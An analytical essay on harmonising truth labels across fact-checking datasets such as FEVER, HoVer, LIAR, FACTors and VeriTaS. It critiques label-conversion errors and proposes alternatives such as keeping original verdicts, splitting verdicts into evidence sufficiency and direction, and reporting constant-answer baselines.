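Thibault and colleagues collected 75 datasets with about 121 million entries, and examined 36 datasets of short claims and nine of paragraphs in depth. They consider harmonising the labels "a crucial step to ensure comparability of results and robustness of analyses". These are their rules:

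| Original label | Converted label |
|---|---|
| True, mostly true | true |
| False, mostly false | false |
| Partly true or partly false | mixed |
| Unproven, unrelated, or no information about truth | unknown |

The Snopes corpus had merged half-true and unproven claims, but the rules separate them. The published share of each label shows that the rules were difficult to apply to real files.

HoVer has only two labels, yet 15.28% of its 26,171 claims are "unknown" after the conversion. That is 4,000 claims, the size of the test set, whose labels Jiang and colleagues keep private. The conversion evidently counted hidden labels as "unknown". The same thing happened with FEVER, where 33.6% of the claims are "unknown". Adding the 19,998 private claims in the competition's test set to the NEI claims in the public files gives that share. The test set has equal numbers of each label, so about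 13,300 of FEVER's "unknown" claims are really supported or refuted.

The conversion of LIAR mislabeled statements rated "barely true", PolitiFact's old name for Mostly False. The guide's rules put these statements under false. But 52.29% of the converted statements are labeled "true", while the two ratings that belong in that group make up at most 41% of LIAR. The figures fit only if "barely true" statements were also labeled true. PolitiFact had dropped the name because people misread it in the same way.

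The common labels made a broad comparison possible. Thibault and colleagues ran GPT-4 on more than twenty datasets, and with web search its F1 ranged from 30.8% on a set of health claims to 90.6% on a set from Snopes. They had two experts read GPT-4's reasoning for samples of answers that disagreed with the labels. On LIAR-New, a later set of PolitiFact statements, the reasoning was valid in 55 of 100 cases and invalid in 30. On FEVER it was valid in 38 and invalid in 34. One FEVER claim was "Vietnam is a place", and GPT-4's response was that Vietnam is not just a place but a country.

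Counting these valid answers as errors distorts comparisons between datasets. GPT-4 with search scored 88.6% on FEVER and 69.7% on LIAR-New. If F1 roughly equals accuracy, crediting the valid answers raises the scores to about 93% and 86%, which closes most of the gap. The correction is rough, partly because the experts initially agreed on only 60% of the LIAR-New cases.

Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy and F1 set a reasonable lower limit on the performance of programs that write out their reasoning, but "a terrible upper one". They advise against using labels alone to compare such programs with older classifiers, and recommend reading at least 25 right and 25 wrong answers in every study. When they had a language model compare each answer with the journalists' article, its judgements matched the experts' 68% of the time.

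This finding counts against labels in general, since the Vietnam answer would also count as wrong under FEVER's own labels. But it still weakens the case for a common scheme, because the labels were converted to make scores comparable.

### What a common scheme hides

The most serious objection to a single scheme is that datasets can use the same label names but define them differently. "Shakira is Canadian" is labelled "not enough info" (NEI) in FEVER and "refuted" in FEVEROUS, on much the same evidence. A model that has learned one convention perfectly will make errors under the other, and readers will mistake them for failures of reasoning.

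Supporters of one scheme can answer that datasets should share definitions as well as labels. That would help with thresholds, such as whether "refuted" requires a claim to be impossible or only misleading. But annotators who apply the same definition correctly would still label similar omissions differently, because what a reader can conclude from an omission depends on the source. An encyclopedia article about a singer would probably mention a second nationality, while the abstract of a medical paper leaves out most of what the authors know.

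Another objection is that some subjects need more than three labels, such as when politicians mislead with accurate statistics or medical trials conflict. The usual reply is that people and programs handle the extra labels badly. In *AVeriTeC*'s competitions, programs scored close to zero on the fourth label. *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022) reports that annotators of 200 posts and reposts about vaccines had an agreement (kappa) of 0.61 with seven labels based on Snopes's ratings, and 0.77 when the labels were merged into two.

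Merging labels can only raise raw agreement, though, so the higher kappa mostly shows where annotators disagreed, not that two labels describe the posts better. The merged scheme also grouped "unproven" with "false". A health agency that used those labels would tell people that an untested remedy doesn't work.

### Six verdicts, five rules

Any mapping also discards information, and researchers disagree about which information they can do without. Journalists do have a common format called ClaimReview, a system of tags that fact-checkers add to their web pages so that search engines can read the claim and the verdict. *Untrue.News* (2020), which describes a search engine for false stories, reports that ClaimReview has a five-point scale from false to true but that many fact-checkers did not adopt it. The scale also has no point for unproven claims, so everyone who collects verdicts has to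 write a mapping.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) uses three categories for 214,646 fact-checks in 51 languages. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of language models as fact-checkers, uses five. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) uses six for 118,112 fact-checks from 39 organisations. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) uses two, on the grounds that a statement with both true and false elements is inaccurate overall.

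| Collection | Half true or mixture | Misleading | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibault and colleagues | mixed | no stated rule | unknown |
| *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* | not clear | false | no stated rule |
| *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* | partly false/misleading | partly false/misleading | no label |
| Altuncu and colleagues | partially true | misleading | unverifiable |
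| *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* | false | false | false |

A sixth collection, *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), sorts French and German verdicts into false, true, partially true and other.

Among the 5,000 FACTors claims that Eldifrawi and colleagues used, the share labeled false depends on the mapping. It is 74.7% with Altuncu and colleagues' six ratings, 87.3% if misleading claims also count as false, as in the "playbook" study, and 95.6% with the two-way mapping. A program that always answers "false" would therefore be about 21 percentage points more accurate with the two-way mapping than with the six ratings.

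Merging labels is sometimes harmless. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) merges PolitiFact's Pants on Fire into False because it studies only truthfulness, not ridiculousness. Thibault and colleagues concede that their common scheme loses some meaningful gradations, and they advise users to consider which labels suit their purpose. That is good advice, but it leaves each user to choose labels, which the common scheme was meant to avoid.

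### Claims that never get in

A fixed scheme can also affect which claims researchers collect. Altuncu and colleagues observe that most datasets include only organisations that use rating scales, because researchers can convert those verdicts with just a list of keywords. This leaves out organisations that explain their findings in a sentence or two, whose findings may be the least clear-cut.

For *FACTors*, Altuncu and colleagues read every verdict shorter than five words and found 68 that they could easily convert by hand. These covered 72,309 fact-checks. A dataset limited to those 68 verdicts would have left out the other 45,803, or 39% of the collection.

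They kept these fact-checks by training a language model on the converted ones and using it to rate the rest. The model was right 84.9% of the time in a test, and they reviewed the 1,564 ratings it was least confident about. If it was equally accurate on the longer verdicts, between about 5,400 and 6,900 of the ratings are still wrong. This partly answers the objection, since a fixed scheme does not force anyone to drop awkward claims. But including them adds errors to the labels, probably mostly among those claims.

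Dataset builders were also dropping claims before there was any pressure to harmonise labels. The 2008 RTE organisers threw out pairs on which their annotators disagreed, and Vlachos and Riedel left out verdicts whose data was not online. Even so, a builder with only three labels and a deadline has a reason to skip a claim that fits none of them.

### Keep the original labels and publish the mapping

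Altuncu and colleagues store each organisation's own verdict beside the converted rating. X-Fact, a collection of fact-checks in 25 languages, has published conversion rules. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* later reused and extended them, consulting the sites' definitions where necessary. AmbiFC similarly provides vote shares, which anyone can turn into single labels later.

Keeping the original verdicts alongside the converted labels and publishing the conversion rules takes one extra column and some writing. It answers the objection about lost information, because users can undo a conversion they dislike. It also exposes mistakes, since anyone who knew PolitiFact's scale would have noticed a published line reading "barely true → true". It does not make scores comparable, because two teams can still convert the same verdicts differently. They would also have to name the mapping next to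 the score, as one team did with HealthFC-2 and HealthFC-3.

### Share a name only where the definitions match

Some datasets already use a different name when a single label's definition differs. HoVer uses "not supported" because its annotators could not separate refuted from NEI, and *MedFact* divides NEI into "Not Applicable" and "Uncertain". No one has proposed this as a general rule for the field, which is an inference from these cases. The rule would directly address the objection about hidden definitions. However, it would lengthen the list of names, programs would run unchanged on fewer datasets, and researchers would have to find out which definitions match.

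An easy way to find out would be to have each dataset's annotators label the same few dozen awkward cases, such as Shakira's nationality, Christian Bale's 2010 film and a small trial with an unclear result. A new user would learn more about a dataset's conventions from the answers than from its label names. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the expected benefit is also an inference, based on how clearly the Shakira example separates FEVER from FEVEROUS.

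### Split the verdict

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single label with several scores. The benchmark has 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations, many with images or videos. Four language models read the journalists' article and score four properties: whether any image is authentic, whether the claim presents it in its proper context, whether the text is true, and whether the claim leaves out crucial context. Each score runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means NEI. The overall score, called "integrity", is the lowest of the last three.

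This handles Alice's unbeaten election record well, because the claim scores high on truth and low on context, which shows a user what is wrong with it. The method is also fairly reliable. When people scored 204 of the claims, their overall verdict matched the models' 97.5% of the time, counting only whether it was negative, uncertain or positive. Creating the benchmark cost about $16,500 in fees and computing, plus time on the team's own machines.

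The scoring rule suits the scale because it rewards a program for reporting its uncertainty accurately. The penalty is the squared difference between the program's score and the recorded one, so calling a true claim false gives a penalty of $(−1−1)^2 = 4$ and answering 0 gives a penalty of 1. Suppose a program assigns probability $p$ to a claim being true, and the recorded score will be either +1 or −1. Answering +1 has an average penalty of $4(1-p)$, so it beats answering 0 only if $p$ is above 75%. The answer with the lowest average penalty is $2p-1$.

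But a score of 0 still covers different situations. A claim with no evidence and a claim with equally strong evidence on both sides would both score about 0, although Belnap put them at opposite ends of his ranking. A program that is merely uncertain would also output 0.

Annotators could keep these apart by judging separately whether the evidence is sufficient to decide and which way it points. This version is an inference from Belnap's table and from cases where annotators confused refuted with NEI. No published dataset appears to use it.

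| Evidence | Enough to decide? | Which way does it point? | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper cutting from 1920, for the bakery's opening date | yes | for | supported |
| Small trial in which patients did somewhat better on the drug | no | for | NEI |
| "Shakira is a Colombian singer", for her being Canadian | disputed | against | NEI or refuted |
| The cutting together with the town guide | no | both ways | NEI |
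| Review of the rye bread | no | neither way | NEI |

Annotators for FEVER and FEVEROUS would agree that the sentence about Shakira points against the claim, and differ only on whether it is enough to refute it. Anyone could still convert the two answers into the usual three labels. The scheme therefore resolves the objections about lost information and conflicting evidence, and narrows the objection about definitions.

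Annotators may be able to judge separately whether evidence is sufficient. Atanasova and colleagues' judges, who decided only whether shortened evidence was still sufficient, reached a kappa of 0.81, though they could see what had been removed. The scheme requires a second judgement on every item, and annotators would still need a rule for how much evidence is enough. It also does little to identify claims that are true but misleading, which need something like Rothermel and colleagues' context score.

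### Report each label beside a constant answer

The easiest proposal to adopt changes only how researchers report results. They would give the score for each label and, next to the overall score, the score of a program that always gives the same answer. The 2018 FEVER organisers pointed out that always answering NEI earns a third of the points, Qiu and colleagues recommend separate NEI results in their checklist, and Rothermel and colleagues compare programs with one that always answers NEI. This adds a few rows to a table and addresses the objection that scores on datasets with different label mixes are not comparable. It can't show that two datasets define a label differently.

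One result in *VeriTaS* shows why both numbers are useful. The fact-checking system Loki, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, put 54.8% of the claims from early 2026 in the correct third of the scale. But its average squared error was 1.49, while always answering NEI would give an error of at most 1. Loki's error was 0.15 on claims that were false or misleading and 2.82 on the rest, so it was rejecting most of the sound claims.
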